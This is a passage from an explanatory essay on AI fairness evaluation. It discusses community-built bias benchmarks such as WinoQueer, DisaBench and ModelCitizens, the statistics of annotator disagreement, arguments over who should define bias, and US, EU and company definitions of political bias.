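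A tester could turn some of these complaints into a metric, such as the number of pictures of Language Day that contain Bengali script, but only after someone had told her what to look for. The study does not show how common the failures are, because each participant saw pictures for only four or five prompts, which the researchers chose. All the participants spoke English and nearly half were academics, so other South Asians might have produced a different list. Image generators and chatbots have also improved a lot since 2023, so these mistakes may no longer occur.

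### Turning a survey into a benchmark

A benchmark needs fixed test items, which focus groups do not supply. Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *WinoQueer*, obtained them by asking 295 LGBTQ+ people which stereotypes had harmed them. They put the answers into template sentences to make 45,540 pairs, such as "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". A model's score is

bias score = 100 × (pairs in which the model finds the first sentence likelier) / (all pairs)

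A model with no overall preference scores 50. The 20 models they tested averaged 66.5, and none scored below 55.

The benchmark also gives separate scores for identities that some earlier ones had treated as a single group, which shows differences that one score for all LGBTQ+ people would hide. One version of Google's BERT model scored 64 overall, but 92 for stereotypes about transgender people and 27 for those about pansexual people.

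In an earlier paper, *Towards WinoQueer* (2022), Felkner and colleagues proposed testing whether a community's own words are especially useful for reducing a model's bias. They predicted that further training on text by queer people would reduce it more than training on news about them. In 2023 they tested the prediction on 16 models, using about four million sentences of each kind. The average bias score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 when the models were trained on news, and to 49.5 when they were trained on queer people's tweets instead.

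Half of the models trained on the tweets scored below 50, which means they had started to prefer the same statements about straight or cisgender people. The average distance from 50 was 9.2 points after training on news and 7.5 after training on tweets, so the tweets' advantage is much smaller than it first appears. The researchers found the tweets mainly through hashtags, which anyone can use, and tweets differ from news in many ways besides who wrote them.

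In a later experiment, *GPT is Not an Annotator*, Felkner, Thompson and May (2024) had GPT-3.5 extract the stereotypes from the same survey answers, a job people had done for the original benchmark. They kept the sentence templates and the scoring the same. Nearly a third of the model's extractions expressed a stereotype that the respondent had not mentioned. When the answers were about lesbians, the model reversed the meaning 29% of the time, often by describing women who had reported harassment as harassers.

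Scores on the two versions of the benchmark were only weakly related, with one accounting for 14% of the variation in the other. For a similar benchmark based on a survey of 203 Jewish people, the figure was 73%. The experiment shows that reading a community's answers carelessly can waste them, but GPT-3.5 is far behind today's models. A comparison with human annotators from outside the community would have been more informative.

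### Which stereotypes carried over into Dutch

*WinoQueer-NL* (Beuk and Spanakis, 2026) adapted the benchmark for the Netherlands, starting from 177 English stereotypes. Four Dutch LGBTQ+ reviewers checked the translations, and 43 Dutch LGBTQ+ people then said which stereotypes they recognised and added others.

| What happened to the stereotype | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped after the translation check | 6 | "are groomers", "are snowflakes" |
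| Recognised by too few respondents | 26 | |
| Carried over | 145 | "are abnormal", "are unhappy" |
| Added by Dutch respondents | 22 | "have blue hair", "constantly change their identity/pronouns" |

About 82% of the English list therefore survived. The standard was lenient, since only six to nine people judged each stereotype, and a stereotype could stay if 30% of those with an opinion recognised it. For some stereotypes, two people out of six were enough.

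The respondents' choices made little difference to the average score. The 13 models averaged 50.5 on the full list and 49.3 on the 22 new stereotypes alone. When Beuk and Spanakis kept only stereotypes that at least 70% of respondents recognised, which halved the benchmark, the average was 50.6. High and low scores cancel out in these averages, so a figure near 50 does not mean that the models are fair. The models averaged 79 for non-binary people, 74 for transgender people and 37 for gay men.

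One explanation is that the English list already suited Dutch culture fairly well. Another is that the score depends more on the identity word than on the stereotype. One small Llama model preferred the stereotype in 96% of the pairs about non-binary people but in only 6% of those about gay men. In every model, the size of the preference was almost unrelated to how offensive people found the stereotype. Beuk and Spanakis warn that the frequency of words such as "hetero" and "cis" in the training data can affect the score. If the second explanation is right, the community improved the definition of bias, but the improvement barely changed the score.

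### Insiders and outsiders

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compares toxicity ratings from people inside and outside a targeted group. It uses 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. For each post, three members of the group it was about and three other people rated how toxic it would be to that group. The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of posts.

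When outsiders and insiders disagreed about a post, outsiders were more often the ones who called it toxic, especially if it was about women, LGBTQ+ people or Jews. For posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that insiders saw. A filter trained on outsiders' labels might therefore delete many posts that the people it was meant to protect consider harmless.

Some of the 27.5% disagreement is probably noise. Suppose each person, inside or outside the group, has a 20% chance of calling a certain kind of post toxic. Majority votes by two panels of three would then differ on about 19% of such posts, even though the two groups hold identical views. But noise cannot easily explain why the disagreements lean in one direction, and the difference between the groups' ratings was statistically significant. A second panel of insiders would have shown how much of the disagreement comes from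 group membership.

The researchers also trained a Llama model on each set of labels and tested it on 669 other posts.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' | 72.3% |
| Both groups' combined | 74.9% |
| Insiders' | 75.2% |

The model trained on insiders' labels did best, but it classified only two more posts correctly than the model trained on the combined labels, and about 19 more than the model trained on outsiders' labels. The test also favoured it, because Suvarna and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the insiders' verdict, which a model trained on insiders' labels would be expected to predict better. The result shows that the labels differ in a way a model can learn, but not that one set is more accurate.

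### DisaBench

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) gave affected people more power over the definition of harm than any of the other studies. The three researchers, all at Microsoft, began with five one-hour online workshops in which more than 100 disabled people described how AI models had failed them. Disabled contributors and specialists in red teaming, the practice of deliberately provoking a model's failures, then turned these accounts into categories over five working sessions. Each category had to describe something a tester could observe in a model's output. The disabled contributors could in effect veto a category, because the team dropped any that they did not recognise as a meaningful harm, however easy it was to measure.

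The result was 12 categories. Some, such as stereotyping and erasure, are familiar, while others rarely appear in general safety tests. "Pity and glorification" covers the inspirational stories that the focus groups disliked. "Behavior reinforcement" covers answers that feed a harmful pattern of thought. "Digital strain" covers answers so long or badly organised that people with some cognitive differences struggle to read them.

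The team wrote 175 prompts: 94 meant to provoke a harmful answer and 81 ordinary questions. One of the ordinary questions was how a blind person can cook an egg, and a model suggested touching the hot pan to check whether it was done. Another was written as if from someone who feels unsafe leaving home and wants a list of everything that could go wrong. A complete list can make agoraphobia worse, even though it looks helpful. About one in seven answers to the ordinary questions was harmful.

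Two automatic classifiers, one from OpenAI, flagged only 1% and 2% of the answers that the annotators had labelled harmful. This is good evidence that companies should not rely on such tools to protect disabled users. It is weaker evidence that only disabled people can find these harms, because the classifiers are designed to detect things like hate and threats rather than bad cooking advice.

The team ran the prompts on Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4 and collected 525 answers. All three models are far behind today's best, so the harm rates are weak evidence about current products, and how the annotators disagreed matters more.

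### The arithmetic of disagreement

Four annotators with experience of disability shared the work, and two of them labelled each answer as harmful or safe without knowing which model had written it. They agreed on 382 answers, labelling about 67 of them harmful, and disagreed on the other 143. A fifth rater then decided the disputed answers, labelling 57 harmful and 86 safe.

| How disputed answers count | Harmful answers | Share of all 525 |
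|---|---|---|
| None is harmful | 67 | 12.8% |
| As the fifth rater ruled | 124 | 23.6% |
| All are harmful | 210 | 40.0% |

The highest rate is about three times the lowest, even though every row uses the same annotator labels. Kim and colleagues report 23.6%, and also 17.5% (67 of 382) when disputed answers are excluded. Counting each disputed answer as half a harmful one gives 26.4%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen label is "harmful". This method doesn't need a fifth rater.

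The choice matters less for comparing models, because Llama had the highest harm rate and Phi-4 the lowest both among the agreed answers and after the fifth rater's rulings. A buyer choosing between the three could ignore the disputes, but a company that had promised to keep harmful answers below 20% would have to account for them.

Agreement on 73% of answers sounds fairly good, but two people who label most things safe will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

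kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Of the 1,050 individual labels, 277 (26.4%) were "harmful". Two people labeling at random at that rate would agree 61% of the time (0.264² + 0.736²). The observed agreement was 0.73, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.3, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper reports an average kappa of 0.31.

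Agreement was lowest on pity (kappa 0.09) and erasure (0.18). Kim and colleagues conclude that disabled people themselves disagree about these harms. That is plausible, since one reader may like a story about a blind climber that another finds patronising. To identify erasure, a reader must also decide what an answer should have included.

The annotators disagreed most often in two categories, denial of human rights and advice about identity, where they split on a third of the answers. A category with fewer disagreements can still have a lower kappa, because kappa tends to be low when one label is rare.

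| Invented figures | Both say harmful | Both say safe | Disputed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 1 | 24 | 5 (17%) | 0.19 |
| Category B | 10 | 10 | 10 (33%) | 0.33 |

The annotators disagree on half as many answers in category A, yet its kappa is lower. The benchmark has only 33 answers on pity and 30 on erasure, so changing a few labels could change either figure considerably. The low kappas are a reason to ask more people about pity and erasure, but they do not show how much disabled people disagree.

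The fifth rater is a bigger problem for the headline figure. The rater was an expert in red teaming but had no lived experience of disability. According to Kim and colleagues, this person flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the category. The paper argues that outsiders miss such harms, yet an outsider decided the cases on which insiders had split. Those rulings account for 57 of the 124 answers in the final count, or 46%. A panel of disabled adjudicators might have put the rate well above 23.6%, or below it if some of the answers troubled them less.

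### More valid, or only different?

The argument that involving affected communities makes these tests more valid is strongest for what the tests cover. Disabled people identified harms that questions about toxicity leave out, and South Asian participants saw mistakes that outsiders would probably have missed. The argument is weaker for the labels, because if a researcher defines the right answer as whatever the affected group says, involving the group improves accuracy by definition.

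That definition is more reasonable for some harms than for others. People without disabilities can also recognise physical dangers, such as a hot pan, and DisaBench's annotators agreed relatively well about physical harm. Whether an answer is patronising depends much more on how disabled readers take it, so their judgement is a large part of the evidence. But four annotators cannot represent those readers, particularly when they disagree with each other.

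Kim and colleagues' choice of people also limits what the benchmark can show. They recruited workshop participants through a disability network for employees, so the workshops probably included few people who cannot work or cannot get hired. Such people may depend more on a chatbot's advice about benefits. The three authors also labelled answers themselves, and nobody on the core team was deaf or hard of hearing, although hearing is one of the areas the benchmark covers. They acknowledge that working for an AI developer might lead them, even unconsciously, to prioritise harms that the company can fix. There are moral and political reasons to involve affected people whatever the effect on accuracy, but those reasons cannot show that a measurement is valid.

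DisaBench also has no comparison group. A team of non-disabled people with the same time, pay and reading list might have arrived at most of the same categories. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024) comes closer to the right design. In that study, 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans rated social media comments for toxicity and ableism (prejudice against disabled people). On a ten-point scale, disabled raters gave the ableist comments an average toxicity of 7.07, while three commercial classifiers averaged 2.46. GPT-4, Claude and Llama made a different mistake, rating comments as more ableist than disabled people did, especially comments that were not ableist. These results may not hold outside the United States, and Phutane and Vashistha point out in *Disability Across Cultures* that most research on online ableism concerns Western audiences.

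A controlled comparison would need several teams of disabled people and several of non-disabled people, because a single team's results might reflect one talented member. Some of the non-disabled teams should have training in accessibility, since DisaBench's annotators had professional expertise as well as personal experience, and either could explain what they noticed. All the teams would start from the same material and write their own categories and prompts. Disabled and non-disabled raters would then label the same answers without knowing which team had written the prompt.

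The researchers would also need a standard that neither side had set. They could ask disabled people who had not joined any team to use the models for real tasks over several weeks and record what went wrong, including bad advice they followed and services they gave up on. The benchmark whose scores better predicted those problems would be more valid.

The number of raters would matter more than the number of answers. Suppose the share of answers judged harmful varies between raters with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and is seven points higher on average among disabled raters. The study would need about 32 raters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. DisaBench had four disabled annotators and one outsider, but Phutane and colleagues recruited far more than 32 for each group through an online survey platform.

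## Who should decide what counts as bias

DisaBench gave disabled contributors a veto over its categories, while Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients could only advise on a model the city had already planned. People who want non-engineers to help define bias make four arguments: those affected by a system know things its engineers do not; social scientists know how to define a construct and check a measure of it; anyone who bears a risk deserves a say in it; and choices about values need public authority. Writers often treat these as one argument, but they support giving power to different people.

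### Knowledge

Suppose a city replaces the clerks on its housing repairs line with speech AI and wants to test it for bias. Engineers would probably compare word error rates, the share of words the system gets wrong, between groups of callers. A tenant who stutters could tell them that the system treats a long pause as the end of the call and hangs up. If the system cuts off 30 of every 100 calls from people who stutter and transcribes the other 70 well, their word error rate will still be low, because the lost calls leave no transcript to score.

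Standpoint theory, which comes from feminist philosophy, holds that people in a subordinate position can see things about an institution that those in charge of it miss. In *Learning from the Outsider Within* (1986), Patricia Hill Collins gives the example of Black women in domestic service, who saw white families' lives from the inside but did not belong to those families. Alison Wylie argues in *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003) that people gain such insight by reflecting on their position, often together, and that oppression does not bring it automatically.

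The argument works best for failures that people experience. The tenant knows that the system hung up on her, but she cannot tell whether it hangs up on other callers less often, or whether it put her last request at the bottom of the queue. And once she has explained the problem, engineers can count dropped calls without her. The argument is therefore a good reason to ask her early, but it doesn't show that she should have a vote.

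### Validity

A social scientist would ask what the city means by serving tenants equally well. If it means getting their repairs done, she would check whether callers with high error rates wait longer for a plumber. Truong and colleagues point out that AI researchers usually decide which fairness concerns to measure, and do so ad hoc.

Even the word "diversity" needs to be defined. Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues explain in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) that technical specialists use it to mean the range of speakers in a dataset, while researchers who study users mean whether people can take part on their own terms. An automated phone line for repairs could still hang up on people who stutter, even if its dataset included thousands of them.

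This argument supports social scientists more than communities, and the two can disagree. Teleki and colleagues discuss people who speak through a device, some of whom want a voice that sounds disabled because it is part of who they are. That voice would score low on a well-tested scale of how natural a voice sounds. The user should decide here, since the voice is supposed to represent her. But if she and the social scientist disagreed about whether dropped calls delay repairs, the city's records should settle it.

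Social scientists can show that a measure fits a definition, but their training gives them no special right to choose the definition. Their checks also depend on what they already believe, so a team whose members share political views may find a result plausible when others would question it.

### Fairness

The tenant has a claim to a say, whatever she knows, because she is the one who goes without heating if the line fails. Disability campaigners express this idea as "nothing about us without us". This argument supports a say for affected communities, but not for social scientists unless they also rent from the city.

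The difficulty is deciding who is affected. Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this depends on what the group decides, so nobody can settle the group's membership beforehand. If the city spends more on the repairs line, taxpayers and tenants waiting for new kitchens may lose out too.

Giving affected people a say also does not guarantee a fair result. Suppose the system drops half the calls from 400 tenants who stutter and a fifth of the calls from 5,000 tenants with unfamiliar accents, and the city can afford to improve service for only one group. If everyone votes for the improvement that would help them, the tenants with accents win by 5,000 to 400, even though the tenants who stutter have much worse service.

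### Legitimacy

Someone still has to choose between the two improvements, and tenants who lose will want to know what gave that person the right. Voters choose an elected council and can remove it, but they have no such power over a team of social scientists or a panel of volunteers. Public bodies therefore have a stronger claim to legitimacy than either group, at least when the decision binds people who cannot go elsewhere. A company that makes an optional product needs less authority because its customers can leave.

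Elected bodies can neglect minorities too, which is why discrimination law limits what they may decide. A council's choice can also bring closure to the dispute, so people need a way to reopen it. The four arguments fit together best if authority depends on the question:

| Question about the repairs line | Best claim to answer it |
|---|---|
| What goes wrong on calls? | Tenants, with the call records |
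| Does the measure track who gets repairs? | Social scientists and engineers |
| How bad is each failure for those who suffer it? | The tenants concerned |
| Which failure should the city fix first? | The council, within the law |

### Unpaid work and publicity

In practice, participation often falls short. Sloane, Moss and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), warn of "participation-washing", in which designers gain free labour or a good reputation and participants gain little. They describe much participation as unrecognised work. For example, people who pick out traffic lights to prove they are human may also be labelling images for a company.

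Paying people to take part raises further questions about how much they should earn and what they should control. Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026), in *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, studied Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds datasets about online abuse. For one project, 23 people, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, wrote 2,000 Hindi prompts to test whether chatbots respond safely. They worked in small groups over six 90-minute workshops. Tattle chose hate as the first subject, and the participants chose sex-related crimes as the second.

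Tattle regarded its contributors as experts, so a minimum or living wage seemed too little, but it had no agreed standard for fair pay. It also had to work out what rights contributors kept over their prompts and whose views should guide later decisions about the data. Pay alone would not settle these questions, since a company could still use a well-paid contributor's examples in a filter she opposes.

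Chandhiramowuli and colleagues approach these problems through reparative justice, a theory of what people owe to those they have wronged. On this view, AI companies have neglected Indian languages and the people who are abused in those languages, so involving those people should be part of the remedy. This is a moral reason to share control, whether or not it improves accuracy. The study does not analyse the prompts, so it cannot show that they reveal more than translated English ones would. Its lead author helped Tattle define the two subjects, which gave her close access but made her less independent.

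### Consultation without power

Another objection is that designers listen to people but still make the decisions themselves. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Yang and colleagues reviewed 80 papers and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that projects mostly consulted people and seldom shared control. In *RelAItionship Building* (2025), Kim, Balloli and colleagues applied the earlier paper's four-level scale of participation to 37 projects, some of which fit more than one level.

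| Level | What participants can do | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Give opinions that designers may ignore | 9 |
| Include | Help with parts of a design that others control | 16 |
| Collaborate | Share decisions with the designers | 11 |
| Own | Control the project or its results | 10 |
| Unclear | | 8 |

The researchers deliberately collected varied projects, so the table cannot show how common each level is, even though its figures look more encouraging. When people join also matters. At most 19 of the projects involved participants in deciding what problem to solve.

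Consultation still has some value. Amsterdam's council persuaded the city to drop age from its model, though it could not stop the pilot. A designer can make consultation more honest by giving written reasons for rejecting advice, and by announcing in advance which decisions are open, so that participants know whether they will be deciding anything before they give up their time.

### Unrepresentative recruits

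Participants may also differ from the people they are supposed to speak for. In the recruitment study, Kim, Balloli and colleagues found that researchers started recruitment in 24 of the 37 projects, and participants started it in five. People who would use a system's decisions took part in 24 projects, but people subject to those decisions took part in only 14. In 20 projects, the researchers did not fully document how they had found all their participants.

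Interviews with five AI researchers help explain this. All five relied heavily on personal contacts. One described a colleague who emailed dozens of local nonprofits and could not set up any collaborations. Another left out a relevant group because the extra approvals might have added years to the study. Funders were also less willing to pay for such projects than for defence work. The study by Kim, Balloli and colleagues has the same weakness of relying on personal contacts, because they chose their interviewees from researchers they already knew.

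Random selection is one remedy, and citizens' assemblies already use it, but it can leave out small minorities. About 1% of adults stutter, so a random panel of 100 people has a 37% chance of including no one who stutters (0.99¹⁰⁰). The city would do better to deliberately recruit people who stutter when it asks what goes wrong on calls, and to use a random panel when it asks how to spend taxpayers' money.

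### Disagreement, cost and general-purpose models

Neither remedy makes the members of a group agree. The disabled annotators of DisaBench disagreed on more than a quarter of the answers they judged, and people who use speech devices want different things from a voice. One person may keep a voice that never suited her because her friends now recognise it. Such disagreement is a good reason not to let one spokesperson define bias for everyone, but a weaker reason to leave the definition to engineers, who also disagree and have less at stake. Testers can publish how opinions divided, and whoever has authority over the system can then publicly choose a definition.

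Participation is also expensive. Community organisations need money for staff and participants, and few funders pay to maintain a system after a project ends. Three of the five researchers interviewed said that tools they had built with nonprofits were no longer in use. The cost is easier to justify for a system used to decide who gets housing than for one used to recommend films.

Deciding what counts as bias is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because it may have a billion users and no single affected community. Its developer cannot hold a workshop for every use. A city that uses the chatbot can run its own tests, but it cannot change how the developer trained the model. Developers therefore still need outside advice on choices that affect every use, such as how the model describes religious groups.

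### Three official definitions

Governments might seem the natural choice to decide what counts as bias, since they have public authority. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes voluntary technical guidance, set out a sociotechnical account in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022). President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), took a very different approach. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires certain organisations to assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights.

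| | NIST | US order | EU AI Act's assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Errors and institutional habits that disadvantage some groups | Untrue or ideologically slanted answers | Harm to people's rights, including equal treatment |
| People at risk | Anyone the system treats worse | Anyone who relies on its answers | Anyone subject to its use |
| Who checks | Organisations, if they choose to | Sellers and federal agencies | The organisation using the system, which reports to a regulator |

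Schwartz and colleagues divide bias into three kinds. Statistical bias includes errors from unrepresentative data, and human bias covers systematic, often unconscious mistakes in people's thinking. Systemic bias arises when an institution's ordinary practices favour some groups, even if no one involved is prejudiced. Schwartz and colleagues give institutional racism and sexism as the most common examples.

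The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make AI unreliable when developers build them into it. Three years earlier, one part of the federal government had used these terms to explain bias, whereas the order treats them as signs of it. The two positions conflict slightly less than they seem to, because someone could object to a chatbot that lectures users about systemic racism and still want a hospital to check whether its software overlooks sick Black patients.

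American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait, from disparate impact, which means that a neutral rule harms one group disproportionately. NIST's account covers both. The order condemns discrimination by race or sex, but its examples concern disparate treatment. Trump had already told agencies in a separate order in April 2025 to avoid basing liability on disparate impact wherever possible.

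NIST also warns that comparing groups can miss discrimination against a disabled person. The repairs line might serve disabled tenants as well as others on average, but be useless to one tenant who needs a different way to report a leak. Disability law may entitle her to that alternative regardless of the averages.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, and some private firms such as lenders, to write an assessment of how they will use a high-risk system, whom it may affect and how it could harm those people. They must also plan for human oversight and complaints. The sociotechnical view recommends something similar, but the Act's preamble only suggests involving representatives of affected groups. An organisation could therefore write the whole assessment without speaking to anyone the system affects. The duty was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025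 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months.

### From the "woke AI" order to a contract clause

The order applies to models that the federal government buys. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) says it prohibits AI models that promote certain concepts, but this overstates its reach because companies may still sell such models to everyone else. The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles": models must be truthful, and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

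The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) gave agencies until March 2026 to change their purchasing rules and set up a way for staff to report biased answers. The guidance lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it. Every seller must provide basic documents, such as a model card, and an agency may also ask for the results of bias tests, although the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that sellers would have to measure and disclose political bias. The guidance mentions pairs of political prompts as one method but sets no passing score, so the seller largely decides what to measure.

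The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, tried to be stricter. The lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compare its drafts in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The March 2026 version named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a forbidden dogma and asked contractors to make commercial efforts to comply. The June version dropped the example but required contractors to "ensure" compliance. It also let the government test models with benchmarks that the government would reveal only if it penalised a contractor for bias.

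Contractors objected that the principles were vague, and one trade group said that companies reselling other firms' models could not guarantee neutrality (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, is much milder. It mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" along with the ban on partisan judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may still test for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time.

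This definition of bias has a better claim to legitimacy than one written inside a company, because an elected president began the process and GSA took two rounds of public comments. The June draft's hidden benchmarks would have weakened that claim, because nobody can challenge a definition of bias that the government keeps secret. The final clause leaves part of the problem in place by letting officials add new factors later.

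Elected governments can also contradict each other, so although the legitimacy argument supports having a public body decide what counts as bias, it doesn't settle which one. Colorado had banned "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems. In May 2026 it repealed and replaced that law, with new rules due in January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). Federal officials singled out the old law anyway (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has proposed that companies may be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's output to obey such state laws (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). The federal government could therefore treat a correction that a state requires to prevent discrimination as deception.

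### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias

AI companies have written their own definitions of bias. Anthropic gives a model paired political requests and checks whether it helps both sides equally well. The company also records how often the model acknowledges opposing arguments and how often it refuses.

*Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI tests individual answers for political bias. The prompts cover 100 topics, with wording that ranges from neutral to highly charged. An AI grader checks each answer for five faults: presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, inflaming the user's language, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found that strongly worded liberal prompts made its models less objective than strongly worded conservative ones did. It estimated that fewer than 0.01%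 of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed political bias.

The two tests can give different results for the same model. If a model gives both sides equally thorough answers but presents each as its own opinion, it could do well on Anthropic's main measure and badly on OpenAI's. Even-handedness can also conflict with truth. Suppose reliable figures show that crime in a city fell last year, and one user asks for an essay arguing that it fell while another asks for one arguing that it rose. Two equally persuasive essays would be neutral, but the second would mislead its reader. The federal principles contain the same tension because they include both truth and neutrality.

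In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge models' answers to political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats tended to see a left-leaning slant in most models, and asking a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. Public ratings have more democratic appeal than a company's AI grader, but they measure how slanted an answer seems, and a true statement can seem slanted.

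### Is bias research partisan?

Critics on the right think that much work on bias promotes left-wing politics under a technical name, and they have real examples. The White House order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, and a model that would celebrate the achievements of every race except white people. These were factual errors and double standards, whatever the developers intended. The experiments with realistic hiring prompts also found that models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. A test designed only to protect minorities could overlook this bias.

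The critics also object to definitions such as Corvi and colleagues' rule that opposing special treatment for a group can count as erasing it. Researchers who recruit through personal contacts and advocacy groups are unlikely to meet many people who share this objection. Tattle describes its approach as feminist, so readers can at least take that into account.

Defenders answer that much of this work finds mistakes that anyone should want to correct. When Obermeyer and colleagues changed the target of the health-care algorithm, it got better at finding sick patients, an improvement by the order's own standard of truthfulness. Defenders also point out that calling systemic racism an ideology is a political judgement, and that researchers can check whether a particular institution's rules disadvantage a group. Brown (2026) reports in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*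 that civil rights advocates fear federal policy will stop states from regulating discriminatory systems.

Both sides are right about some cases. Suppose 30% of a country's surgeons are women, and a user asks an image generator for 100 pictures of a surgeon. If five show women, the pictures misrepresent the profession, and both the order and NIST's account give grounds for complaint. If 30 do, the pictures are accurate. If 50 do, some people will welcome them as showing what the profession could become, and others will call them propaganda. Facts can show that five is inaccurate, just as they can show that a racially mixed crew of Vikings is, but they cannot show that pictures of surgeons ought to match the present workforce.

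A company could avoid much of this argument by letting the user choose. The federal guidance allows this, since it permits a judgement that the user has asked for. This would not work for a hiring tool, because the user is the employer and the person at risk is the applicant.
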